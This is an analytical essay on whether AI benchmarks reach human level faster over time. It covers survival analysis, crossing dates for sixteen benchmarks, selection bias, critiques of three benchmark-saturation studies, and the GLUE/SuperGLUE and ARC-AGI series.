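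Showing that benchmarks are saturating faster requires comparing old and new ones at the same age, which a snapshot of how many are saturated today doesn't do. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 42.9% of benchmarks from the past 24 months were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The older ones had at least three more years to saturate, so this small gap doesn't establish that new benchmarks now saturate almost at once. A fair comparison would require the share of older benchmarks that were saturated when they were two years old. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

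Survival analysis makes better use of the recent benchmarks. Actuaries developed it to estimate how long people live from records in which many of the people are still alive. Someone alive at 70 has a lifespan of at least 70 years, and an actuary who left out everyone still living would badly underestimate how long people live. Similarly, a benchmark that AI hasn't solved after three years has a time to human level of more than three years. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *SATzilla* (2011), a paper on choosing the fastest program for hard logic problems, also has censored data, from programs that were stopped before finishing, and recommends using each stopping time as a lower bound on the running time.

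The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates survival one year at a time. Suppose there are ten benchmarks. AI solves two in their first year, so 80% survive. Three of the remaining eight are only a year old, so the second-year calculation excludes them. AI solves one of the other five in its second year, so 80% of those survive. Multiplying 80% by 80% gives an estimate that 64% of benchmarks last more than two years. Leaving out the three young benchmarks from the start would give 57%, which is too low because it ignores that they survived their first year. Assuming that all three will survive their second year would give 70%.

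AI researchers already use survival analysis for other purposes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the number of steps an AI agent takes before it makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that haven't done so by step 20 as censored. It also reports the average number of steps, within those 20, that agents take before making such a claim. A similar summary would suit benchmarks well, such as the average number of years they stay unsolved within, say, their first five. No published study appears to have applied survival analysis to the time benchmarks take to reach human level.

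The method assumes that the benchmarks with missing endings are otherwise like the rest, which may be false if researchers lose interest in tests on which AI makes no progress.

### Elapsed times for sixteen benchmarks

The table below has the twelve benchmarks from the Our World in Data chart and four others. Most of the crossing dates come from Visual Capitalist and Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans*, another version of the same list. Both sources give only the year, so many of the elapsed times could be off by almost a year in either direction. Where the list gives no figure for the human score, the entry is marked "as plotted", meaning the score used in the chart.

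| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | AI reached it | Years taken | Source for the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | As plotted | 2017 | 25 | Voronoi |
| MNIST | 1998 | As plotted | 2018 | 20 | Voronoi |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 94.9% | 2015 | 6 | Voronoi |
| Visual Question Answering | 2015 | About 80% | By 2023 | At most 8 | Stanford HAI |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | One crowdworker's answers | 2018 | 2 | Voronoi |
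| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | Crowdworkers' majority vote | 2018 | Under 1 | Voronoi |
| GLUE | 2018 | As plotted | 2020 | 2 | Voronoi |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | Mostly majority votes | By early 2021 | At most 1.5 | *The Benchmark Ceiling* |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 95.6% | 2023 | 4 | Visual Capitalist |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% | December 2023 | 3.25 | Google |
| HumanEval | 2021 | As plotted | Not by August 2023 | About 2 or more | Visual Capitalist |
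| GSM8K | 2021 | As plotted | Not by August 2023 | About 2 or more | Visual Capitalist |
| MATH | 2021 | An olympiad gold medallist | 2024 | 3 | *International AI Safety Report* |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | Average rater | Between 2023 and early 2025 | About 1 to 2.5 | Contextual AI; Kazemi and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | Just under 70% | September 2024 | 0.8 | OpenAI |
| OSWorld | 2024 | About 72% | Not by the end of 2025 | More than 1 | Stanford HAI |

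The ImageNet baseline, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, is the better score from two people who had learned many of the categories. Other baselines would change several of these dates. In Stanford's 2026 report, the best AI score on OSWorld was within six points of the human score, so AI may well have passed it since.

Sources disagree about some of the times. Meta AI gave about 18 years for MNIST and about one for GLUE, while the table lists 20 and two. Only the disagreement over GLUE matters much.

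### Does the trend keep its sign?

One way to compare selections is to plot the years each solved benchmark took to solve against its release year, then fit a straight line for each selection. A negative slope means newer benchmarks took less time. For benchmarks without an exact time, the calculation below uses 0.5 years for SQuAD 2.0, 1.5 for SuperGLUE, 1.75 for BIG-Bench Hard and 8 for Visual Question Answering.

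| Solved benchmarks included | Number | Change in time taken for each later year of release |
|---|---|---|
| All those on the Our World in Data chart | 10 | 9.7 months shorter |
| The same without MNIST and Switchboard | 8 | 3.5 months shorter |
| The same without ImageNet as well | 7 | 1.2 months longer |
| Language tests since 2018, with MATH and GPQA Diamond | 8 | 0.8 months shorter |
| The same, with one year for GLUE instead of two | 8 | 0.3 months longer |
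| ImageNet and later, with Visual Question Answering, MATH and GPQA Diamond | 11 | 4.5 months shorter |

Time to saturation falls steeply across the full set of benchmarks, but nearly two-thirds of that fall disappears when MNIST and Switchboard are removed. ImageNet accounts for the rest. Among the seven benchmarks on the chart released from 2016 onward, the newer ones took slightly longer to saturate.

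Language tests since 2018 show no visible trend in time to saturation. The slope is positive or negative depending on whether GLUE lasted one year or two, and either slope is far smaller than the errors in the dates. SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and SuperGLUE took two years or less to saturate. HellaSwag, MMLU and MATH, which came out between 2019 and 2021, took three or four years. GPQA Diamond, which came later, took ten months.

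A list of dates can also mislead when one advance solves several benchmarks at once, because the newest benchmark always has the shortest time from release to human level. OpenAI's o1 reached human level on MATH and GPQA Diamond in the same year, when MATH had been out for about three years and GPQA Diamond for ten months. MATH's time was therefore more than three times as long as GPQA Diamond's, even though the same model reached human level on both.

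Progress on benchmarks may often come in jumps. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, describes three. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to answer many of the easier language questions. Reasoning models later solved some of the maths tests, and coding agents have since solved tasks that benchmark makers had thought were hard. If progress does come in jumps, the time models take to reach human level on a test depends heavily on how soon the next jump follows the test's release.

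Adding slow benchmarks weakens the trend if they are recent, but can strengthen it if they are old. Visual Question Answering came out in 2015 and may have taken up to eight years to saturate, so including it makes the fall in saturation times since ImageNet steeper. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles proposed in 2011, would do the same, because language models didn't come close to human performance on it until about 2019. Compared with these two, ImageNet's six years doesn't look unusual for a test of its time.

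Unsolved benchmarks from recent years are evidence against faster saturation, but the slopes above leave them out because they have no crossing date. HumanEval and GSM8K had each gone unsolved for about two years when Visual Capitalist made its list. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) came out in 2019 and was still far from solved in 2021, when the Dynabench paper discussed it but left it off its chart. By then it had lasted longer than GLUE did, by Meta AI's count.

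Some of these tests can be included by measuring the share of benchmarks that AI solved within two years of release. AI solved none of the three benchmarks from before 2010 that quickly, but it solved four of the five released between 2016 and 2019, all except HellaSwag. Of the seven released from 2020 to 2024, it solved GPQA Diamond within two years but not MMLU or MATH, and the dates for the other four are too vague to tell. The share for this last group is therefore between 14% and 71%, compared with 80% for the group before it. The groups are very small, but they show no sign that the share has kept rising.

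### MNIST and Switchboard

MNIST and Switchboard influence the trend more than all the other tests combined. Unlike the others, they were in use for many years, mostly when researchers had far less computing power and had not yet turned to large neural networks. A common date for the change is 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

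Counting from 2012 instead of from each test's release gives a rough idea of how much of the time to human level had passed before then. Counted from 2012, AI took six years to reach human level on MNIST, five on Switchboard and three on ImageNet, an average of just under five years. Counted from release, the same three tests took 17 years on average. The seven later tests on the chart took about two years on average, so the time still falls when counted from 2012, but only from about five years to two. This method somewhat overstates the speed of modern methods, because earlier researchers had already done part of the work by 2012.

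MNIST is also unusual because it was nearly solved when it came out. The best systems its makers tested in 1998 already misread fewer than one digit in a hundred. Most of the 18 or 20 years went into the last fraction of a percentage point, on digits so badly written that people sometimes misread them too. Comparing MNIST with GLUE, where the first systems scored many points below people, tells us little about how fast AI improved in either period.

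Switchboard's line starts at least six years after the test came out, because the Our World in Data file has no results for any benchmark before 1998. The chart therefore shows at most 19 of the 25 years.

The two tests still belong in some comparisons. Contextual AI's 2023 claim that AI solves tests faster now than it did before modern neural networks requires data from before 2012. But that early data is misleading when the same chart is used as evidence that the times are still getting shorter. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* contrasts MNIST and ImageNet, which drove progress for years, with a present cycle "compressed to months". The contrast includes nothing between those two periods, so it can't show whether the cycle shortened once or is still getting shorter.

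### Is the fall too large for selection?

A defender of the charts could accept all these biases and still argue that they are too small to explain the trend. Selection might make saturation appear to take two years instead of three, but the times fell from more than a decade to a year or two, so at least part of the drop must be real.

Right truncation can't explain the short times for benchmarks released from 2016 to 2019. GLUE came out in 2018 and had been available for eight years by 2026, so if AI had needed seven years to solve it, the table would show seven.

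But selection can also make old benchmarks seem to have lasted longer than they typically did. By the time Kiela and his colleagues chose tests for their chart in 2021, a benchmark from 1998 that AI had solved by 2001 would have been long forgotten. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, which is how this forgetting begins. MNIST and Switchboard may be famous partly because they lasted so long. In the invented example with times between one and nine years, suppose that people remember only the very old benchmarks that took at least seven. The old benchmarks on the chart would then average eight years and the two-year-old ones 1.5, a fall of more than 80% from selection alone.

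In that example, however, no benchmark takes more than nine years. Selection could produce times of 20 and 25 years only if AI needed that long to solve a good share of all benchmarks, including recent ones. Many tests from the 2000s and 2010s would then still be unsolved today. In Deveci and Ataman's collection, only two of the benchmarks from before 2024 were still unsolved, one of them ActivityNet, a 2015 test of recognising what people are doing in videos. This is evidence against selection as the whole explanation, although an 80% score is below human level on many tests and companies may quietly drop tests on which their models do badly.

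The table allows a rough calculation of how many slow tests would have to be missing. The five benchmarks from 2016 to 2019 took two years on average. If chart makers overlooked others from those years that will take 25 years each, as Switchboard did, it would take 18 of them to raise the average to MNIST's 20 years. That is hard to believe, so the fall since the 1990s is probably too large for selection alone to explain, at least if MNIST and Switchboard were roughly typical of their time.

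The fall in saturation time since ImageNet could much more easily result from the choice of benchmarks. Adding five overlooked benchmarks that each take ten years to saturate would raise the average for 2016 to 2019 to ImageNet's six years, and a chart maker could easily miss five among the thousands that exist.

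## What larger samples of benchmarks show

Researchers who collect benchmarks by a fixed rule, and include unsolved ones, should miss fewer slow-to-saturate benchmarks than chart makers do. Three studies have done this, with 3,765, 60 and 52 benchmarks. All three report that saturation is common, but they define it differently, and none compares how long old and new benchmarks lasted before saturating.

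### A census of 3,765 benchmarks

The broadest of the three is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, which Simon Ott and four colleagues published in 2022. It uses data from Papers With Code and covers 2,447 computer vision benchmarks and 1,318 language benchmarks. The record scores run from 2008 to mid-2021, so they predate ChatGPT.

About half of the benchmarks (1,935) had results from three or more dates. To get a useful curve, Ott and colleagues required at least five results over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, or about one in six. This rule favours popular tests, because researchers concentrate on a few benchmarks. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined.

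Some benchmarks have several measures, such as accuracy and error rate, so the 654 benchmarks produced 1,079 curves. An algorithm sorted the curves by shape into three groups.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Plateau followed by a jump | 241 | 22% |

Ott and his colleagues write that scores may plateau because they have reached the test's ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. The plateau looks the same in each case, so the 35% of benchmarks in the second row did not necessarily all saturate early. The first row is equally unreliable as a count of unsaturated tests, because Ott's team's example of steady growth is ImageNet, where progress had nearly stopped by 2021, according to Stanford.

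The groups also cannot support a claim about speed, because they show how progress was spread over a benchmark's recorded life but not how many years it took. Before sorting the curves, the researchers rescaled each one so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1, and resampled them all to a common length. A benchmark that levelled off six months into a two-year record therefore has the same shape as one that levelled off three years into a twelve-year record.

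The rescaling also treats the best result so far as the ceiling. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 50% to 80% in its first year and stays there until the data end. The test is then classified as an early plateau. If a new method raises the score to 95% a year later, the same test would be classified as a plateau that ended in a jump.

### Was saturation faster in recent years?

Ott and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks quickly trend toward stagnation or saturation, and that this was "especially marked in the recent past". If they are right, this would support the claim that AI solves new tests faster than it solved earlier ones. But they don't break the three groups down by release year, which is the comparison needed to support their conclusion about the recent past. They make a similar claim about language tests in their introduction, citing earlier work.

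The closest evidence in the paper is a map of what happened to language benchmarks each year. Many were new in 2018 and 2019, and from 2019 a large number had no new records, or no results at all. Saturation would produce this pattern, but so would researchers moving on to other tests. The data cutoff exaggerates the pattern, because any benchmark whose next record came later looks finished. Ott and his colleagues acknowledge this problem for 2021, when the most benchmarks appear abandoned.

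One table in the census counts how many benchmarks have at least one result and how many have results from three or more dates. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues later reprinted it as evidence that saturation is "becoming increasingly prevalent", but it doesn't show that. A benchmark used only once is left out of the second count whether or not models could solve it, and the table doesn't compare one year with another.

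The data also have large gaps. To estimate their size, Ott and his colleagues drew 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read 365 of these papers, and 14 reported a record score. At that rate, the full set would contain about 291 papers with records. Papers With Code had records from 95 papers, about a third of that number. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a little over a half from sampling error alone.

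Missing records can make steady growth on a test look like a plateau if Papers With Code lacks the last few improvements, or like a jump if it lacks some in the middle. The researchers consider the coverage good enough for overall patterns, which is reasonable if the gaps are spread evenly. They also cite an analysis that found some bias toward recent work, which could distort a comparison between early and late benchmarks. Nobody can simply extend the census to the present, because the site shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, although its data remain public.

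### Sixty language benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and more than thirty colleagues, covers the period that the census missed. Most of its 60 benchmarks come from reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A search of highly cited papers added only two more. The researchers then excluded tests with images, unclear scoring or outdated results, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final benchmarks range in age from one month to more than nine years.

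Restricting the sample to text may raise the share of saturated tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the usual recipe for benchmarks obsolete. That recipe uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours. Epoch AI advises makers of new tests to drop at least one of these features. A text-only sample leaves out tests with images or video, which are one place test makers are looking for harder tasks.

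Akhtar and her colleagues use the strict sense of saturation, in which the top scores are too close to tell apart. They find high or very high saturation on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including very high saturation on 14. Those counts depend on how they calculate the saturation index.

Let s₁ be the best score on a benchmark, s₅ the fifth best, and n the number of items. The first step estimates how far apart two such scores could be through chance in the choice of items:

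SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

The second divides the actual gap by this amount, and the third turns the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything less as very low.

The exponent α sets how much the number of items matters. In ordinary statistics it would be 1, so a test with 900 items would count as 900. The study uses 0.5, which means taking the square root, so 900 items count as 30. It does so because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With α at 1, the largest tests would have such small margins of error that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

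Suppose a benchmark has 900 items, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 86%. The top of the fraction is 0.09 + 0.1204 = 0.2104.

| α | Items counted | SE | R | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.459 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 0.5 (the study's choice) | 30 | 0.084 | 0.48 | 0.80 | High |
| 1 | 900 | 0.015 | 2.62 | 0.001 | Very low |

The same scores can therefore put a benchmark at either end of the scale. An ordinary significance test would support the last row, because it treats two scores as different when they are more than 1.96 standard errors apart, and these are 2.62 apart. With the study's setting, saturation is high even though a standard test can tell the models apart.

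On this benchmark, the ordinary test would stop separating the two models once the gap fell below about three points. By this standard, the study's setting is too lenient, because it gives a high index for any gap up to about five points, and the full item count is too strict, because it gives one only for gaps below about 0.9 points.

### How much depends on the settings

The study reports how the results change with α and with the number of top models compared.

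| Change in settings | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that stay at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α of 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α of 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues defend the index by pointing to the first column of results. A rank correlation of 0.92 means that the benchmarks stay in nearly the same order, and most of those that change level move only to a neighbouring one. This supports claims about which benchmarks are more saturated than others well, but it doesn't support the count of 29 benchmarks with high saturation. When α rises from 0.5 to 1, about 49 of the 60 benchmarks change level, and all of them must move down because, in the formula, a larger item count can only lower the index. The number with high saturation could then be much smaller than 29, but not larger.

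The paper works through five real benchmarks with α at 0.5. The last column below repeats the calculation with the full item count.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index in the study | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
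| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

The order is the same in both columns, as the researchers say it should be, but only LiveBench keeps a high index. MATH-500 drops to low saturation even though its best model scores 99.2%, so the full count is not simply the right setting.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The paper defines saturation as scores that are close together and near the ceiling, and stagnation as scores that are only close together. The index can't separate the two because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has the highest index of the five, even though its top models score only about 79%. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have plenty of room for higher scores. Stagnation can also end after a breakthrough,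 and the conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

Scores can also bunch together because AI companies' models have become more similar in ability. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that the gap between American and Chinese models has almost closed. If five companies release equally good models in the same month, the index rises on every benchmark the models take, including hard ones. The benchmarks then become less useful for choosing between the models, but the rise is weak evidence of how quickly AI solved the tests.

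*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also uses the default settings, with the same five models and the same α, so its levels carry the same uncertainty. It adds seven writing benchmarks to the collection.

### Older tests are somewhat more saturated

Of the benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. This gap is weak evidence even that tests saturate with age. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest. The paper's abstract says that saturation rates increase with age, but the body describes the trend as modest and not statistically significant. If each of the two groups contains about twenty benchmarks, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points or more in over 40% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, treats the figures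 as suggestive and not as evidence for a law of benchmark aging.

Even a large and significant difference would not show that saturation is getting faster, because the study has no figures for the older tests when they were two years old. The table gives three invented histories, each of which fits the study's figures if those figures are rounded and the newer tests are treated as two years old.

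| What happened | Older tests saturated at age two | Older tests saturated now | Newer tests saturated now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation got faster | 20% | 55% | 43% |
| No change | 43% | 55% | 43% |
| Saturation got slower | 55% | 55% | 43% |

The study measured only the last two columns, which are the same in all three histories.

Besides age, the number of items predicted saturation most consistently, but this is partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items. In the example with scores of 90% and 86%, increasing the items from 900 to 3,600 lowers the index from 0.80 to 0.63 with the same scores. The advice to build larger tests is sound because they measure small differences more precisely, but that follows from statistics and can be known without surveying benchmarks.

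### Private questions and expert writers

The study found no reliable link between keeping questions private and saturation. The slides include a stronger claim under "Myth Busting", that private test sets have no protective effect.

That is too strong for the data, which include 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If privacy halved the share of benchmarks that saturate, from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the study would probably find no effect. The main benefit of privacy may also be more trustworthy scores rather than slower saturation. A private test can saturate just as early as a public one if models have learned the skill it tests.

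Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. But the crowdsourced ones were older on average, and the researchers say that age still complicates the comparison. Benchmarks in several languages also looked more durable than English ones, but age explains that difference, since they were 33 months old on average and the English ones were 49.

The paper lists both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond as expert-written, yet both have high saturation indexes. The index for MATH-500 is 0.92. The top five GPQA Diamond scores in the paper range from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.88 with the test's 198 questions. Epoch AI says that GPQA had "remarkable staying power" but was clearly saturated by May 2026. Expert questions seem to have delayed GPQA's saturation without preventing it.

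The study names BIG-Bench Hard as an expert-written benchmark that remains unsaturated, but this is doubtful because reports on new models stopped including it once the best ones had passed 90%. If a leaderboard lacks the newest models, its old scores stay spread out and the index stays low. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards are out of date in this way. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), another audit of many benchmarks, finds that tests known to be saturated appear less often in recent reports on frontier models, so the problem probably affects old benchmarks most.

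### The tests that three companies report

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), a study of 52 benchmarks, used a simpler measure. It counted a benchmark as solved once any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google scored at least 80%. Its appendix gives every benchmark's release year, so the share solved can be calculated by release period.

| Release year | Benchmarks | Solved by August 2025 | Share solved |
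|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2022 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| 2023 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 17% |

By this count, models had solved 71% of the benchmarks from before 2025. The only two unsolved benchmarks from before 2024, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, test video understanding.

Right truncation would produce the steep fall down the last column even if the speed of saturation were constant, because the newest tests had been out for eight months at most. The row for 2024 is more informative. It shows fast saturation, whatever happened to earlier tests, because models had reached 80% on half of the 2024 tests by the time those tests were between eight and twenty months old.

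The apparent speedup may be overstated because some of the "new" tests contain old questions. Deveci and Ataman date MATH-500 to 2024, but its problems come from MATH, which appeared in 2021. Akhtar and her colleagues date the same test to March 2021. MMMLU, another 2024 entry, is a translation of MMLU into 14 languages. A model that already does well on the original has a head start on a subset or translation, so giving these a new release date makes recent tests seem to be solved faster.

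The 80% threshold also means different things on different tests. On HellaSwag, it is well below the human score of 95.6%, but on GPQA Diamond, it is above the score of OpenAI's experts, which was just under 70%.

### Comparing the three samples

| Study | Benchmarks | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues | 3,765, of which 654 have usable curves | Papers With Code, up to 2021 | The shape of the record scores over time |
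| Akhtar and colleagues | 60, text only | Mainly developers' reports, 2022–2025 | How close the top five scores are |
| Deveci and Ataman | 52, including images and video | Three companies' results, up to August 2025 | Whether any model has scored 80% |

The measures can disagree about the same benchmark. LiveBench, with a best score of about 79%, has very high saturation by Akhtar and her colleagues' index but would count as unsolved under Deveci and Ataman's rule. The two recent studies share more than twenty benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

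Both recent studies support the weakest of the three claims, that AI solves new tests quickly. Models had reached 80% on half of the 2024 tests within twenty months, and 43% of the language benchmarks less than two years old had top scores close together. The 43% could be much lower with a different α, and some of those benchmarks may have stagnated well below their ceilings. Both samples consist mostly of tests that AI companies chose to report. The census adds little here because its method discarded how many years each benchmark took.

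Only Ott and his colleagues say directly that AI solves new tests faster than it solved earlier ones. They say so in a remark about the recent past, and their published analysis doesn't test it. The two later studies each describe a single point in time, so their results are equally consistent with a speed-up, a constant speed or a slowdown.

None of the three can show that AI progress is accelerating. Ott and colleagues say their analyses are mainly about how researchers use benchmarks, not gains in AI capability. The share of tests that are saturated does not measure how much AI has improved, and it would rise if test makers published easier tests.

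Researchers could still use the census data to settle part of the second claim. The data include dated results for hundreds of benchmarks, so a researcher could compare how far scores rose within two years of release on tests from 2014 and on tests from 2018. That would show whether the pace changed during the years when neural networks became the dominant approach in vision and language, but not what has happened since 2021.

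## Comparisons that hold more of the test constant

When a benchmark's makers also make its replacement, they tend to keep the subject, the question style and the way they measure human performance. This makes it easier to compare how long AI systems took to reach human level on the two tests than on unrelated tests, such as handwritten digits and school maths. GLUE and SuperGLUE are the best-known pair. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has had three versions since 2019.

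### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced nine language tasks in April 2018, when the best system scored 70.0. Thirteen months later, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 examples for each task and found a human average of 87.1. The best system stood at 83.9 on 24 May 2019. Thirteen days later Microsoft reached 87.6, passing the human average just under fourteen months after GLUE's launch.

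That date depended on one task, working out what a pronoun refers to. Earlier systems had scored 65.1, the score for always giving the most common answer. Microsoft found a method that scored 89.0. That gain of 23.9 points on one of nine tasks added about 2.7 points to Microsoft's average, which beat the human average by only half a point.

Several of the same researchers released SuperGLUE in May 2019 (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and asked other researchers to propose new ones. They received about 30 proposals, tested the suitable ones on people and on Google's BERT, and dropped tasks that BERT did too well on or that people couldn't do without extensive training. Where a task had no human score, they measured one with a method modelled on Nangia and Bowman's.

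| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2018 | May 2019 |
| Best score at release | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| Starting gap | 17.1 points | 18.3 points |
| 95% of the gap closed | About 13 months | About 5 months |
| Human level reached | 6 June 2019, just under 14 months | 29 December 2020, about 20 months |

The last two rows differ on which test saturated faster. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) reports that Facebook's RoBERTa scored 84.6 on SuperGLUE less than three months after BERT set the starting score. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that Google's T5 scored 88.9 in October 2019, less than a point below the human baseline. Scores on GLUE had taken more than twice as long to get that close.

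The last point then took fourteen months. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a score of 90 would be reached by May 2020, but it wasn't. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), Microsoft's model of that name was the first single model to pass the human average, with 89.9 against 89.8. Endicott recounts in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* that in the next eight days, Google scored 90.2 and a combination of DeBERTa models scored 90.3.

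SuperGLUE lasted about six months longer than GLUE before models started to surpass human performance. Contextual AI defines saturation that way in a 2023 post, yet the post says SuperGLUE was saturated "even faster" than GLUE, which is right about how quickly scores came close to human level. The eighteen months given in *The Benchmark Ceiling* is also slightly short if the count starts with the May 2019 SuperGLUE paper.

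The date when AI passed the human average on SuperGLUE also depended on one task. DeBERTa beat people on only three of the eight tasks, but it led by nine points on MultiRC, a reading task with errors in its answer key. Without MultiRC, people would have had the higher average, 93.1 to 91.9. The T5 team had already noticed that their model beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD while trailing overall, and they suspected that the scoring on those two tasks favoured machines. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautions that a higher average doesn't mean AI had passed people on every task.

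The six-month difference removes one of the standard examples of a speed-up, but it doesn't show that AI progress slowed between the two tests, because the results depend so heavily on single tasks. The exact dates also settle the doubt about GLUE in the straight-line fit for language tests released since 2018. With fourteen months for GLUE and twenty for SuperGLUE, the slope is almost exactly zero.

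Sam Bowman of New York University, who worked on both benchmarks, told VentureBeat in January 2021 that SuperGLUE could detect little further progress and that no successor was coming soon. The series therefore has only two benchmarks.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, and people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one.

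AI made little headway on the test for more than four years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched through combinations of simple operations. By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000. The 2024 contest raised the best score to 55.5%. Soon afterwards, about five years after the test came out, an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task, passing what Chollet and colleagues call the nominal human baseline.

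They call it nominal because nobody had properly measured human performance on the hidden tasks. Only two people had tried them in the initial tests, scoring 97% and 98%. If those scores are the human baseline, o3 fell well short of it. The versions of o3 that OpenAI later released publicly scored lower, with one at 53%, so a chart restricted to public models would show a later crossing.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grid format but dropped tasks that a program could solve by brute-force search. An analysis of the 2020 contest had found that the entries together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by such search. Many of the new tasks combine several rules or require several steps, each depending on the result of the last.

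This time the makers tested 407 members of the public, paying each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. They kept a task for the scored sets only if at least two people had solved it. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is based on this rule, so it doesn't imply that any one person could solve every task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 60% as the average person's score, while Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 75% of attempts when every task counts equally.

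In May 2025 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. The model that set it, a released version of o3, had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, so the new test had reopened most of the gap between AI and people. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, are 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. If they are right, AI passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2 within eighteen months of the test's release, and perhaps well before that.

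The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the series, notes in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that this was the first major change of format. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting. The foundation included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

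### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

The first two versions count correct answers, whereas ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many moves a system needs. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, takes roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed a level as the human baseline, h. A system that completes the level in a moves scores

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. Later levels count for more, because early ones mainly teach the game. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

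Squaring the ratio keeps scores low until a system is nearly as efficient as people and then makes them rise steeply.

| Moves compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| Five times as many | 4% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| 26% more | 63% |
| The same number | 100% |

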